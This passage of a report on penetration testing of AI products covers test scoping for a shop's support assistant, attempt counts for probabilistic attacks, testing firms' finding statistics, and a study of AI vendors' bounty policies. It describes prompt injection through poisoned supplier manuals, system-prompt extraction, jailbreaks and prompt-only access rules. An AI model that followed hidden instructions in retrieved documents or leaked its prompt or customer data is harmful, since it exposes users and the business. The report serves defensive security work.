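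LevelBlue also warns against two kinds of bad test. In one, the testers go through a list of known attack categories without understanding how the product works. In the other, they produce a clever jailbreak that has no consequence for the business and gives the engineers nothing clear to fix.

### A scope statement for the support assistant

Suppose the shop and its testers agree on this:

> The testers may attack the support assistant on the shop's staging site for five working days. The scope covers the chat page, the server behind it, and the assistant's use of the customer-record tool. The testers will look for common web flaws, direct prompt injection and disclosure of the system prompt. They will have two customer accounts with invented orders. Denial-of-service attacks and the AI developer's model and servers are out of scope.

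It looks reasonable, and many buyers would sign it. It omits most of two layers.

| Layer | In scope | Openly out of scope | Missing without mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Chat page, server, system prompt, the tool when the model calls it | Nothing | The tool when someone calls it directly |
| Model | Its response to hostile messages from a customer | Attacks on the model itself, such as extraction | Its response to hostile text in a document |
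| Data | Stored conversations, if a web flaw exposes them | Nothing | Vector database, import of suppliers' manuals |
| Infrastructure | The staging server, as seen from outside | The AI developer's servers | The shop's cloud account, software packages and model access key |

The last column is the worrying one. The import script is missing because nobody brought it up, whereas somebody had a reason to exclude the AI developer's servers.

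Testing on a staging site also narrows the scope. A staging site is a copy for trying out changes, and its settings can differ from those of the live site, so the test wouldn't find a debugging page left on by mistake in the live product. OWASP AI Exchange advises testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production.

The shop could fix much of this with one more sentence: "The testers may upload documents through the supplier portal, query the vector database with each account's credentials, call the customer-record tool directly and read the settings of the cloud account." The shop owns or controls all of these, so it doesn't need the AI developer's permission.

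### How much access the testers get

Testers may not have access to every part of the system that is in scope. SRLabs tests in three stages, first as an ordinary user, then with knowledge of the prompts and how the tools connect, and finally with access to the architecture and source code. It holds that each stage reveals flaws that the others can't.

A tester with only a customer's login can send hostile messages to the shop's assistant and try to open other people's conversations. A tester with a description of the customer-record tool knows which parameters it accepts and can target them. A tester with the code may spot a missing ownership check in minutes.

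Some of the tests that OWASP AI Exchange recommends cannot be run from the chat page. For instance, it recommends sending forged tool calls directly to the part of the application that checks permissions, bypassing the model. If the only rule against editing other people's orders is a sentence in the system prompt, a forged call to edit one will succeed. A tester using the chat page might see the model refuse and wrongly conclude that the application enforces the rule.

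Giving testers extra access, such as the source code, partly makes up for their lack of time, since a tester has a week and an attacker may have months. The usual argument for giving them little access is realism, because an outside attacker doesn't have the source code either. Realism matters more when the client wants to know whether its own staff would detect an attack.

### Do testers miss the model or everything else?

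Practitioners disagree about which half of an AI product is more likely to go untested. NVISO, a security consultancy, worries about the model. Its main example is a chatbot launched with a rule never to reveal its system prompt. The team had tested the rule against known jailbreak patterns, but two days after launch a user extracted the prompt with a variation the automated tests had not included.

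The story is good evidence against relying on a fixed list of attacks, but weaker evidence that conventional testers ignore the model, since this team tested it and still missed the flaw. NVISO also accepts that traditional methods work for the code around the model, such as login checks, output filters and limits on the number of requests.

SRLabs worries more about that surrounding code. It tests in what it considers the order an attacker would meet the parts:

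1. Exposure and configuration, such as debugging pages and admin interfaces that anyone can reach.
2. Identity and privilege, meaning what the assistant's accounts and access tokens allow it to do.
3. The rest of the application, including the server, its interfaces and its logs.
4. The model and its use of tools and memory.

(SRLabs isn't entirely consistent about this. It also says that it starts from two tests of tools and memory. One checks whether a tool does only what its description tells the model. The other checks whether text saved in one session can influence a later one.)

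One reason for the order is that the easiest way into the deployments SRLabs has tested has been an ordinary security flaw. Its published case is a company's AI assistant that was open to the internet with the debug mode of Django, a common web framework, switched on. From there, the researchers found a path to administrator credentials and then to the identity tokens the assistant held, without having to touch the model. SRLabs calls this "one case, not a population" and says it has not yet completed a study of how common such flaws are.

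The other reason to check permissions early is that they limit the damage a prompt injection can do. SRLabs argues that an injection needs three things to do damage, which are private data within the assistant's reach, untrusted text going into the model, and a way to send data out. In the shop, these could be the customer records, a supplier's manual and a link in the reply that carries data to the attacker's website. Removing any one of them stops the leak, whatever the attacker writes. This is a strong argument because nobody can test every possible prompt, but a narrower permission limits what any prompt can do. It doesn't cover all damage, since an injection that changes a delivery address needs a tool that can edit orders but no way to send data out.

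SRLabs illustrates the problem with an invented assistant that needs only to read the user's own support ticket and search public help articles. Its account can also read every ticket in the company and the internal wiki, call the user-administration interface and use a directory token outside the application. Anyone who takes control of the assistant gets this extra access too. Real systems can be harder to check because the permissions belong to several identities. For Amazon Bedrock, Mitigant's *Effective Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* lists separate roles for agents, document stores, the functions that carry out agents' actions and model customisation, as well as access keys. A tester working only from the chat page would not see these roles or keys.

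The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since NVISO still uses conventional tests for the surrounding code and SRLabs also tests the model. OWASP AI Exchange recommends combining the two approaches because an MCP server, for example, can have database injection flaws as well as problems with prompts. Some firms, including KoreLogic, offer prompt injection and traditional web attacks in the same service. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which tests to run first, which matters because whatever comes last in a five-day test is likely to get the least time. One anecdote on each side can't show which half testers neglect more often. Counts of findings, the subject of the next section, are better evidence.

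For the shop, I would follow SRLabs' order but reserve time for testing the model. Configuration and permission checks are comparatively quick and produce the same result each time, while model tests can take any amount of time.

### How many attempts are enough?

The model takes so long to test because its output varies. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* independent attempts, all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

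With *p* = 0.1, ten attempts reveal the flaw 65% of the time. A tester who stops there will miss it in about one case in three. Reaching 95% takes 29 attempts, and rarer successes need many more:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that ten attempts reveal it | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 2% | 18% | 149 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

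If a prompt has a low success rate *p*, testers need roughly 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence that a prompt doesn't work, because its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

These figures are for a single prompt. Trying 200 attack prompts 29 times each takes 5,800 requests, and a person or a program has to judge every response. OWASP AI Exchange recommends pairing each attack with an automatic check where possible. If an attack is meant to trigger an action, the check should look for the action itself, such as a changed record, because the model's reply may not mention it. Testers should also vary the wording, with synonyms or different encodings, in case a filter recognises only the original.

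A test can require more requests than the provider permits. OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to circumvent rate limits, and Microsoft bans automated tests that generate excessive traffic. LevelBlue lists a "query budget" among the items to settle before a red team starts. If the budget allows only three attempts per prompt, the test will miss most attacks that succeed only occasionally, even though the model layer is formally in scope.

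Testers can make the output more repeatable by fixing the random seed and setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. NVISO considers these settings useful for checking whether a change has broken something, but no substitute for testing behaviour. If the settings make every answer identical, testers learn no more from 29 attempts than from one. If the live product runs at a higher temperature, testers will miss some of the responses that customers see.

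A low success rate may still be serious. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing rare outcomes that would do great harm. Suppose a poisoned manual takes over the shop's assistant only 1% of the time. If 500 customers a day ask about that product, the attack will succeed about five times a day with no further work by the attacker.

### The report and the retest

OWASP AI Exchange recommends that each finding include a success rate and the steps to reproduce it. For agents, the severity rating should also reflect how much the agent can do without a human, whether the effect lasts beyond one session, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo it.

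Testers differ on what to report. SRLabs includes a flaw only after confirming that an attacker can reach it and showing what the attacker would gain, and it doesn't count odd output alone as a vulnerability. A firm that records every successful jailbreak will report more model flaws for the same product. SRLabs also tells clients which problems it ruled out, which many clients would find as useful as the list of flaws.

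OWASP AI Exchange's advice on coverage is the best protection against forgotten layers. Before the test, the parties should agree on the minimum coverage: which layers the testers will cover, how deeply, and with how many attacks. For retrieval, they should also name the document sources and access boundaries. Afterwards, the testers should report anything they didn't test, such as a route into the document store, as a finding rather than assume it is safe.

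Under the shop's original scope statement, the report would then contain entries such as "Import of suppliers' manuals: not tested" and "Cloud account permissions: not tested". Listing these gaps as findings is better than describing the scope in a paragraph at the front, since companies usually assign findings to someone and follow them up. But OWASP AI Exchange doesn't give numbers for the minimum, so a client could still set a very low minimum.

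Microsoft and the testing company NetSPI developed a shared framework to make AI tests consistent and repeatable. In a customer story by NetSPI, Daniel Moore of Microsoft says that without structured criteria any test effort would be "completely ad-hoc". NetSPI has used the framework in 28 tests for Microsoft. A customer story is bound to be favourable, but Moore's point seems right, because two reports are hard to compare if the testers chose different parts to examine.

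Some clients will resist the advice on coverage. Schellman observes that most people first want a test because somebody has asked them for a report. Such clients want a short list of findings to show their customers, without entries marked "not tested". A tester who adds those entries can also appear to be trying to sell the next test.

In a retest, the testers check whether the repairs work. One request may be enough to confirm that a missing ownership check has been added. But if a prompt injection used to succeed 10% of the time, one failed attempt is almost no evidence of a repair, because 90% of attempts failed before the repair too. The testers need 29 failed attempts in a row before the chance of getting that result from an unrepaired system drops below 5%. They should also try variations of the injection, since the repair may block only the exact wording in the report.

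A retest that covers only the reported flaws will miss any layer the first test missed. The product may also have changed since the first test. OWASP AI Exchange recommends running prompt injection tests regularly, and at least before deployment. SRLabs repeats its model evaluations whenever a client changes the model or its version. But a customer that rents a model may not know when it changes. Under its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI may update its services periodically and promises notice only when an update materially reduces what they can do. OpenAI wouldn't necessarily have to give notice of an update that made the shop's assistant easier to hijack.

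## What do penetration tests of AI products find, and in which layers?

Penetration testers of AI products mostly report application flaws and prompt injection. They report few flaws that clearly belong to the data or infrastructure layers. The published figures don't show whether those layers are sound or few testers have looked at them.

The figures come from three companies that sell penetration tests. Cobalt has published two breakdowns of its findings, one covering 2024 and one published in 2026. BreachLock published its first in July 2026. CyberCX, an Accenture company in Australia and New Zealand, publishes how often its AI tests find a severe issue.

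### Cobalt's findings by layer

In 2024, the most common finding in Cobalt's tests of AI products was SQL injection, a web flaw that long predates chatbots. By the time Cobalt published *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), prompt injection was the most common by a wide margin.

| Category | Meaning | Layer | 2024 | 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | An attacker's input reaches the database as a command | Application | 19.4% | Not given |
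| Insecure output handling | The application passes the model's output to a browser or another program without checking it | Application | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | Model and application, plus data if the text is in a stored document | 11.5% | 37.6% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | An attacker saves a script in the product, and it runs in other users' browsers | Application | 9.7% | Not given |
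| Model denial of service | Heavy requests slow the model down or run up its bill | Application or infrastructure | 5.5% | Not given |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The model's replies reveal private data | Model, application or data | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| Overreliance | People or programs trust wrong output | No single layer | 2.4% | Not given |
| Excessive agency | The assistant has more tools or permissions than it needs | Application | Not given | 4% |
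| Insecure plugin design and model theft | A tool accepts unsafe input; someone copies the model | Application (plugins); model or infrastructure (theft) | Not given | 0.5% |

In 2024, at least 43.6% of findings were clearly in the application layer (SQL injection, insecure output handling and stored cross-site scripting). In the 2026 data, only 14.2% were clearly in that layer, while 43.8% were prompt injection or information disclosure, which can involve several layers. Neither set of findings has a category only for the data layer.

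Sorting findings by layer is hard because most of these categories describe an attack or its result, not the part at fault. In one of Cobalt's cases, a financial company gave a model access to transactions and user information so it could detect fraud. Testers used prompt injection to get personal details and the names of database tables. Cobalt lists the case under both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. The model followed the hostile prompt, but the application's permissions determined how much it could leak. The fix included restricting the model to the data fields it needed.

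Cobalt doesn't say how many findings these percentages represent, but it could easily be only a few hundred. The smallest total that fits all seven shares for 2024 is 165 findings, including 32 SQL injections and 19 prompt injections. The 2026 shares, together with the severity rates Cobalt gives for each category, fit a total of 402. Larger totals are also possible. Cobalt calls plugin flaws and model theft "catastrophic when they land" because it rates 50% of them as serious. If the total is 402, that 50% could be one serious finding out of two.

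### From SQL injection to prompt injection

The rise in prompt injection from 11.5% to 37.6% is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that AI products have become more vulnerable to prompt injection, or that their developers have stopped making mistakes that allow SQL injection.

Cobalt's names for AI flaws barely changed between the two breakdowns, which both use an older version of OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language model applications. OWASP's 2025 version dropped the separate categories for insecure plugin design and model theft and added one for system prompt leakage, according to *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (Latent Breach, 2026). The 2025 version also has a category for weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings. Cobalt's 2026 figures still use the older categories, so a poisoned vector database would have to go under another heading, probably prompt injection.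 OWASP has revised the list again, so future comparisons will be no easier. Excessive agency is now third on the list, according to *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026).

The larger change is in which findings Cobalt chose to publish. Its 2024 chart covers 67.2% of findings and mixes AI-specific flaws with ordinary web flaws. The 2026 figures include only AI-specific flaws, which make up 58.5% of findings. The other 41.5% could include many SQL injection flaws. Joe Brinkley, who wrote the 2026 article, says that a web application with a language model is still vulnerable to SQL injection.

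Brinkley sorts the flaws into four groups by frequency and severity but describes only three, omitting the group for flaws that are both rare and less severe. SQL injection does not appear in the three he describes. If it still made up 19.4% of findings, it would be the second most common flaw and belong in one of them, so either it has become much rarer or Cobalt left ordinary web flaws out.

The kind of test may have changed too. Cobalt's *AI/LLM Methodologies* describes three levels of AI test, one of which concentrates on prompt injection. Cobalt (2024) already listed prompt injection among the common test cases for AI products, but a customer who buys the test that concentrates on it will mostly get prompt injection findings. Cobalt doesn't publish how many tests of each level it carried out.

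A few tests that looked only for prompt injection could produce the whole change. If 19 of 165 findings are prompt injections, adding 69 more from such tests raises prompt injection's share to 37.6% (88 of 234) and lowers SQL injection's from 19.4% to 13.7%, although no product has become more or less secure.

Cobalt's advice to customers could have a similar effect. Its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) recommends treating AI testing as a separate discipline instead of folding it into web and API tests. If the online shop followed this advice, its web testers might find a SQL injection flaw in the assistant's server, and Cobalt would presumably count it as a web finding. The advice may be good, but it makes the AI figures a poorer guide to the flaws in AI products as a whole.

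### CyberCX and BreachLock

CyberCX's *2026 Hack Report* (2026) draws on more than 7,500 engagements of all kinds over three years. Half of the penetration tests of AI applications found at least one severe flaw, almost double the rate for web applications (CyberCX, 2026). A synthesis, *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* (2026), defines severe as high or critical and gives the web rate as 26%.

That is a rate per test, so it doesn't show how many flaws an AI product has. A test with a wider scope is more likely to find at least one severe flaw. AI also isn't the worst category, since 71% of CyberCX's internal network tests and 78% of its assessments of Active Directory (the system that manages staff accounts on many company networks) found a severe flaw. The company doesn't say how many AI tests it ran.

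The 50% may not apply to untested AI systems, although Shadow AI Watch treats it as the chance that one has a severe flaw. CyberCX's customers are not a random sample. They pay for security testing, which suggests that they take more care than most companies, as Shadow AI Watch says, and this would lower the rate. They may also send their riskiest products to be tested, which would raise it.

CyberCX lists seven common kinds of flaw but doesn't say how often it found each. The most interesting is an access rule that exists only in the model's input. Suppose a shop's code adds to the input that the customer is number 4127 and may see only her own orders, and no other code enforces this. The customer can then write a message that gets the model to treat her as someone else. The flaw is in the application, which should have checked her identity itself.

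CyberCX also found excessive permissions and authentication problems in connections that use MCP, which are both application-layer problems. Prompt injection, weak guardrails, missing content filters and exposed system prompts involve both the model and the application. The seventh finding, biased output, is not a security flaw. None of the seven is specifically about document stores or the software that serves the model.

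BreachLock's *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report* (2026) includes more evidence about the data layer. Its chart of AI findings has these shares:

- prompt injection, 28%
- sensitive information disclosure, 18%
- excessive agency, 15%
- data and model poisoning, 12%
- system prompt leakage, 8%
- supply chain flaws, 6%
- four other categories, 13% between them

BreachLock's poisoning category includes systems that index documents from untrusted sources without checking them for hidden instructions. The company says this import step is often the weakest security control in a retrieval system. This supports the concern about the shop's supplier manuals, which the original scope statement left out.

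The shares add up to 100%, so BreachLock sorted every finding into OWASP's list, which has no category for SQL injection. This puts ordinary flaws in odd categories. Stored cross-site scripting appears under improper output handling, the newer name for insecure output handling. Broken access control appears under sensitive information disclosure, and missing security headers, a common web configuration mistake, appear under misinformation. BreachLock's headline claim that 100% of the AI applications it tested had flaws from OWASP's list is less impressive than it sounds, because any application with at least one finding counts.

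BreachLock's numbers are also inconsistent. It uses 28% both for prompt injection's share of findings and for the share of applications that have it, but elsewhere it says 42% of applications have it. For malicious instructions in a vector database, it gives 22% of applications under supply chain flaws but 12% under vector weaknesses. These figures suggest that BreachLock's testers find poisoned-document flaws with some regularity, but the exact share is unclear.

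### Severity

Cobalt rates 32% of its AI findings as high or critical risk, compared with 12% of findings across all its tests. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), an independent analysis of Cobalt's data, has the same figures.

| Category in Cobalt's 2026 data | Share rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | 50% |
| Excessive agency | 37.5% |
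| Prompt injection | 34.4% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 28% |
| Insecure output handling | 24.4% |

Weighted by frequency, these categories account for about 19 of the 32 percentage points. If the 32% describes the same set of findings, the other 13 points come from the 41.5% of findings that Cobalt doesn't describe. About 32% of those would then be serious, roughly the same rate as in the charted categories. Nobody outside Cobalt can say which layers the undescribed findings belong to.

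Cobalt's 2025 and 2026 results probably share many findings, because the 2026 dataset covers tests from a five-year period and the 2025 report used AI tests from 2022 to 2025. This overlap would keep the two results close together even if newer products had improved. That weakens Cobalt's argument that the gap between AI and other software can't be due to AI's novelty because it has lasted for two years.

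All three firms find serious flaws relatively often in AI products, but the size of the gap also depends on how many minor flaws a firm records. BreachLock rates 12.7% of its AI findings as high or critical, well under half of Cobalt's rate. Across all its tests, it records about 107 findings per engagement, of which roughly one is high or critical. Its AI findings are therefore about 13 times as likely to be serious as its average finding, while Cobalt's ratio is 2.7. This difference has little to do with AI. More than half of BreachLock's findings are encryption failures, such as expired certificates, which lower its overall severity rate.

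### Why customers leave so many flaws open

In Cobalt's 2026 data, customers had resolved 38.4% of their serious AI flaws, up from 21% a year earlier. The rate for APIs was 77.3%. Cobalt says two AI flaws remain open for every one resolved, but its figures give a ratio of 1.6 to one.

Some of these flaws are hard for a customer to repair because they are in a rented model. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollmann attributes the low rate largely to problems inside models. The shop can't retrain the model it rents. It can report the problem to the AI developer and wait, switch to another model, or add safeguards around the model to limit the damage.

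Even the AI developer may be unable to fix prompt injection completely. The attack exploits a basic limitation of current language models, according to the Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026). Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, so BreachLock calls the available defences probabilistic, meaning that they make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out.

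But the rented model can't explain everything. Cobalt describes four AI cases in detail, and in each one the recommended repair is largely within the customer's control. The recommendations included output filters and a better system prompt for a tutoring chatbot that produced unsuitable material for students, and a request limit for a fraud detector that testers had overwhelmed with requests. In the other two cases, the recommendations included narrower permissions.

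A rough calculation suggests that customers were also slower than usual to repair the ordinary web flaws in their AI products. SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting made up 29.1% of Cobalt's 2024 findings. If they made up the same share of serious findings, and customers repaired them at the 69% rate that Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot* gives for serious flaws in all tests, those repairs alone would account for 20 of the 21 percentage points in the first AI figure. Customers would then have repaired almost nothing else. Cobalt could settle this by publishing repair rates for each category.

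Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* gives two further reasons for the low rate. Too few staff understand both security and AI, and most AI projects are too new to have mature security processes. The rate may also look lower than it will eventually be because AI findings are probably newer on average than web findings, and a flaw that testers reported shortly before Cobalt exported its data counts as unresolved.

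It could also help explain why the typical repair time rose from 19 to 36 days. Cobalt interprets the rise as a good sign, because it thinks customers who once repaired only the easy flaws have started on the hard ones. That is plausible, but repair times cover only resolved flaws, so closing old flaws will raise both the repair rate and the repair time. Cobalt also calls the 19 days a mean in its 2025 report and a median in its 2026 report, so the 19- and 36-day figures may not be comparable.

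### Findings reflect where testers look

None of these figures measures neglect, because a finding requires both a flaw and somebody who finds it.

Suppose the shop's application layer has 10 flaws and its data layer has 20. The testers spend most of their week on the application and find six flaws there (60%), but only two in the data layer (10%). The shop's managers read in the report that 75% of the findings are in the application, so they put next year's security budget there. After the shop repairs everything in the report, four flaws remain in the application and 18 in the data layer.

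The expected number of findings in a layer is its number of flaws multiplied by the share that testers find. In this example, the data layer has twice as many flaws as the application layer, so the report will contain more application findings if testers find more than twice as large a share of the application's flaws. If the data layer is out of scope, testers will find none of its flaws, however many it has.

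Changes in findings over time can also reflect changes in testing. BreachLock reports that design and business logic flaws rose from 8% to 16% of findings in its web tests, and attributes this partly to more sophisticated testing. Tools also affect what testers find. In Cobalt's 2026 survey, 78% of security teams said automated tools had missed critical flaws. Cobalt, which sells human-led tests, argues that automated tools are especially bad at prompt injection because they send single messages, while a real attack may take a long conversation.

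The data layer may deserve more attention than it gets, judging by Cobalt's 2025 survey. When asked what worried them about generative AI, 46% of respondents chose disclosure of sensitive information and 42% chose poisoning or theft of data or models, but Cobalt's testers most often found SQL injection and unsafe handling of output. Cobalt's explanation is that testers find the routes to an attack, while security staff worry about the result. This is probably right for information disclosure, since SQL injection is a common way to steal data. It works less well for poisoning, which doesn't appear among the published findings for either year. Poisoning may be rare in Cobalt's customers' products, but a tester with access only to a chat page would be unlikely to find it.

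A company can estimate what its testers missed by hiring two teams that don't share their results. Suppose one team finds six flaws in a layer and the other finds five, with three in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, which suggests that it finds about half of all the flaws in that layer. Its five findings then suggest a total of about ten, two more than the eight the teams found together. The estimate will be too low if both teams miss the same difficult flaws, and the method doesn't work for a layer that neither team is allowed to test. None of the three firms publishes such estimates alongside its counts, perhaps because few customers would pay for the same test twice.

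## Which flaws do AI vendors' disclosure and bounty policies accept?

AI vendors that publish rules on AI flaws nearly always accept reports of flaws that expose other people's data or bypass access controls. They usually reject reports of jailbreaks and hallucinations. But most vendors don't mention AI flaws in their rules, and more than a third give outsiders no way to report a flaw of any kind.

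The rules affect which layers outside researchers examine. Few will spend a week on a company's document store if the company may refuse to pay for what they find.

The best evidence is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of 264 AI vendors presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Its results are easier to trust than a testing company's survey because the three University of Edinburgh researchers declare no conflicts of interest with the vendors and have published their data. However, the study only describes policies as they stood around August 2025.

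### How the study worked

Piao and colleagues drew their sample from product lists by Gartner, a research firm whose customers use the lists to choose software. They took nine categories, including generative AI apps, coding assistants, model providers and data-science platforms, and grouped the products by company.

The sample excludes companies that merely install a chatbot on their website, such as the online shop from earlier sections. The researchers' preliminary look at smaller vendors that use off-the-shelf AI suggests that these vendors have not yet written AI flaws into their policies. A random sample of companies with AI products would therefore probably give worse results.

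For each vendor, the researchers looked for a policy in three places:

- its security.txt file, a standard page that tells people where to report flaws
- the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr
- web search results, which they read by hand

They found policies or contact details for 168 vendors and neither for the other 96. They may have missed some that exist, but an outside researcher trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

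The team then divided each policy into up to 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour (a promise not to sue good-faith researchers). They found 48 vendors that mention AI flaws, and 422 passages about these flaws, by searching for keywords and reading manually. Two researchers independently labelled 100 of these passages. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The first author labelled the rest alone.

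The team collected older versions of the same 48 vendors' policies from the Internet Archive and the platforms' change logs. This history leaves out any vendor that once mentioned AI flaws but had stopped by 2025.

### Who has a policy

| What the vendor offers | Share of 264 vendors |
|---|---|
| Bounty programme | 40% |
| Disclosure policy without payment | 16% |
| Only a contact address or form | 8% |
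| No reporting channel | 36% |

Piao and colleagues compare the 64% of AI vendors that have any disclosure channel with the 72% of Fortune 100 companies that run bounty programmes. It would be fairer to compare the 72% with the 40% of AI vendors that pay bounties, which widens the gap from 8 to 32 percentage points. Many AI vendors are young companies, though, and a start-up can't be expected to match the largest American corporations.

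Only 18% of the vendors mention AI flaws. Another 24% describe only traditional flaws, and 22% have a policy too vague to classify.

Policies differ widely between types of vendor. Among model providers, 48% mention AI flaws and only 8% have no reporting channel, whereas 68% of data-science and machine-learning platforms have no channel. The researchers suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot. That might explain why a vendor receives few reports, but it is a poor reason to have no reporting channel. Companies use these platforms to prepare data and train models, so a flaw in one could affect the data and infrastructure layers of many products.

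The study sorts vendors into three profiles, whose names need some care:

| Profile | Vendors | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 that actively encourage AI reports, 29 that add AI to their existing rules, 8 that send AI reports to a separate unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 | Vendors with a policy or contact address that doesn't mention AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 with no reporting channel, 7 that refuse AI reports |

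Although 39% of vendors are "restrictive", only seven of them, under 3% of the sample, specifically reject AI reports. The others have no channel for reports about anything. Two of the seven are the travel site Tripadvisor, which rules out attacks on its AI systems, and the bank Nubank, which describes its exclusion of language model applications as temporary.

(The counts don't quite agree. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports all mention AI, which makes 53 rather than 48. On that count, 20% of vendors mention AI flaws instead of 18%.)

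"Proactive" is a generous label for the eight vendors with a separate channel, since they generally don't treat AI issues as security vulnerabilities and pay nothing for them. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) offers some evidence that payment matters. In 68 cases where a programme had cut its bounties by at least 20%, valid reports fell by an average of 22% over the next 12 weeks, and critical ones fell by half. HackerOne earns money from bounty programmes, and the report doesn't mention a comparison with programmes that kept their rates. A decline is what one would expect after a cut, but some of it could have happened anyway as researchers ran out of easy flaws.

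Policies that don't mention AI are the hardest to interpret, because the vendor may still accept AI flaws under general terms. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, didn't mention AI in its policy, but it had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's machine through prompt injection. Another 49 such vendors host their policies on platforms whose reporting forms offer categories for AI flaws. A researcher can file a report there under "prompt injection" but can't know beforehand whether the vendor will accept it.

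### Accepted and excluded flaws by layer

Piao and colleagues found 140 statements, each placing a type of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table groups them by this report's layers rather than the study's own categories.

| Layer | Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Data access, such as reading another customer's data | 9 | 0 |
| Application | Authorisation (doing something without permission) | 8 | 0 |
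| Application | Authentication (getting past a login) | 2 | 0 |
| Application or infrastructure | System integrity | 5 | 1 |
| Application or infrastructure | Resource consumption | 1 | 1 |
| Infrastructure | Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Data | Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Model or infrastructure | Model extraction (copying the model) | 9 | 1 |
| Model | Inference (working out facts about the training data) | 4 | 1 |
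| Model | Adversarial examples (inputs crafted to cause mistakes) | 4 | 1 |
| Model | Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Model | Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |
| Several | Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Several | Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Several | Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Several | Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Several | Policy violations | 4 | 1 |
| Unclear | Others | 3 | 4 |

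For the three types of flaw that clearly belong to the application layer, the count is 19 acceptances and no exclusions. These are old security problems, and a vendor that excluded them would give researchers the impression that it tolerates flaws such as customers being able to read each other's files.

Whether vendors accept a model-layer flaw seems to depend on whom it would harm. Nine of the ten statements put extraction in scope, meaning the copying of a model, which would lose the vendor valuable intellectual property. Jailbreaking usually harms someone other than the vendor, and eight of the 11 statements put it out of scope.

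Ten policies accept prompt injection and four accept jailbreaking. The two attacks can use nearly the same words, but they differ in what the attacker gets. One vendor accepts a flaw only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. Under that rule, a poisoned manual that makes a shop's AI assistant change a customer's delivery address would qualify. A manual that makes the assistant send customers to a fake payment page might not, because no account has changed, even though the customers lose money.

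Few statements concern the data and infrastructure layers. Seven cover data poisoning, and five cover the supply chain. The researchers collected only the AI-specific parts of each policy, so vendors may still accept other reports about these layers. For example, a vector database left open to the internet would count as an ordinary configuration mistake under many existing rules. A document with hidden instructions is harder to fit into the old categories, so someone who finds one has less guidance on whether a vendor would accept the report.

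All these counts are small. If one more vendor put hallucinations in scope, the accepted share would rise from 14% to 25%. For prompt injection, 71% is the share of statements mentioning it that accept it, not the share of all AI vendors. The ten accepting statements come from at most ten companies, under 4% of the sample. The paper also gives two percentages each for harmful output (42% and 45%) and hallucinations (14% and 17%), and only 45% and 14% match the counts in its table.

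The category for harmful or insecure output is probably too broad to be useful. It covers both a chatbot that insults a customer, which is a content problem, and an application that runs the model's output as code, which is a serious security flaw. Glean, which sells workplace search, explicitly accepts reports of the second kind. If the researchers counted Glean's entry here, at least one of the ten acceptances has little to do with harmful content.

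33 bounty programmes publish what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty use the same rates as for other flaws, nine pay more than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four pay less. No programme pays more for an AI flaw than its maximum for a traditional one.

### Are the reasons for exclusion good ones?

Seven vendors exclude some AI flaws on the grounds that the model is behaving as expected. The travel company Skyscanner, for instance, describes some issues as acceptable behaviour for a language model. This reasoning works for invented facts, which every language model produces sometimes, but it would also exclude every prompt injection, because language models normally follow instructions in their input. A better test is whether the product was meant to do what it did. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that run programmes, recommends writing this down in advance,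 for example by stating that the assistant should not access other users' data. A shop could then reject a report that its assistant gave a wrong delivery estimate and accept one that it revealed a stranger's address, without arguing over what a model normally does.

Eight vendors give the most common reason, which is that the researcher has shown no security impact. It is also the strongest reason. Google points out that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and a customer who tricks a shop's AI assistant into swearing at him has not harmed the shop's other customers. A vendor has limited money and should spend it on flaws that let people harm others.

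An outside researcher may be unable to show a flaw's impact. Suppose a researcher uploads a manual containing a harmless hidden instruction through the supplier portal, and the shop's assistant follows it. To prove that such an instruction could expose customer records, she would have to read some, which the rules probably forbid. The flaw may also become harmful only when the shop gives the assistant another tool. Some vendors that encourage AI reports therefore make exceptions for strong proofs of concept, and the travel site Priceline reviews AI reports case by case.

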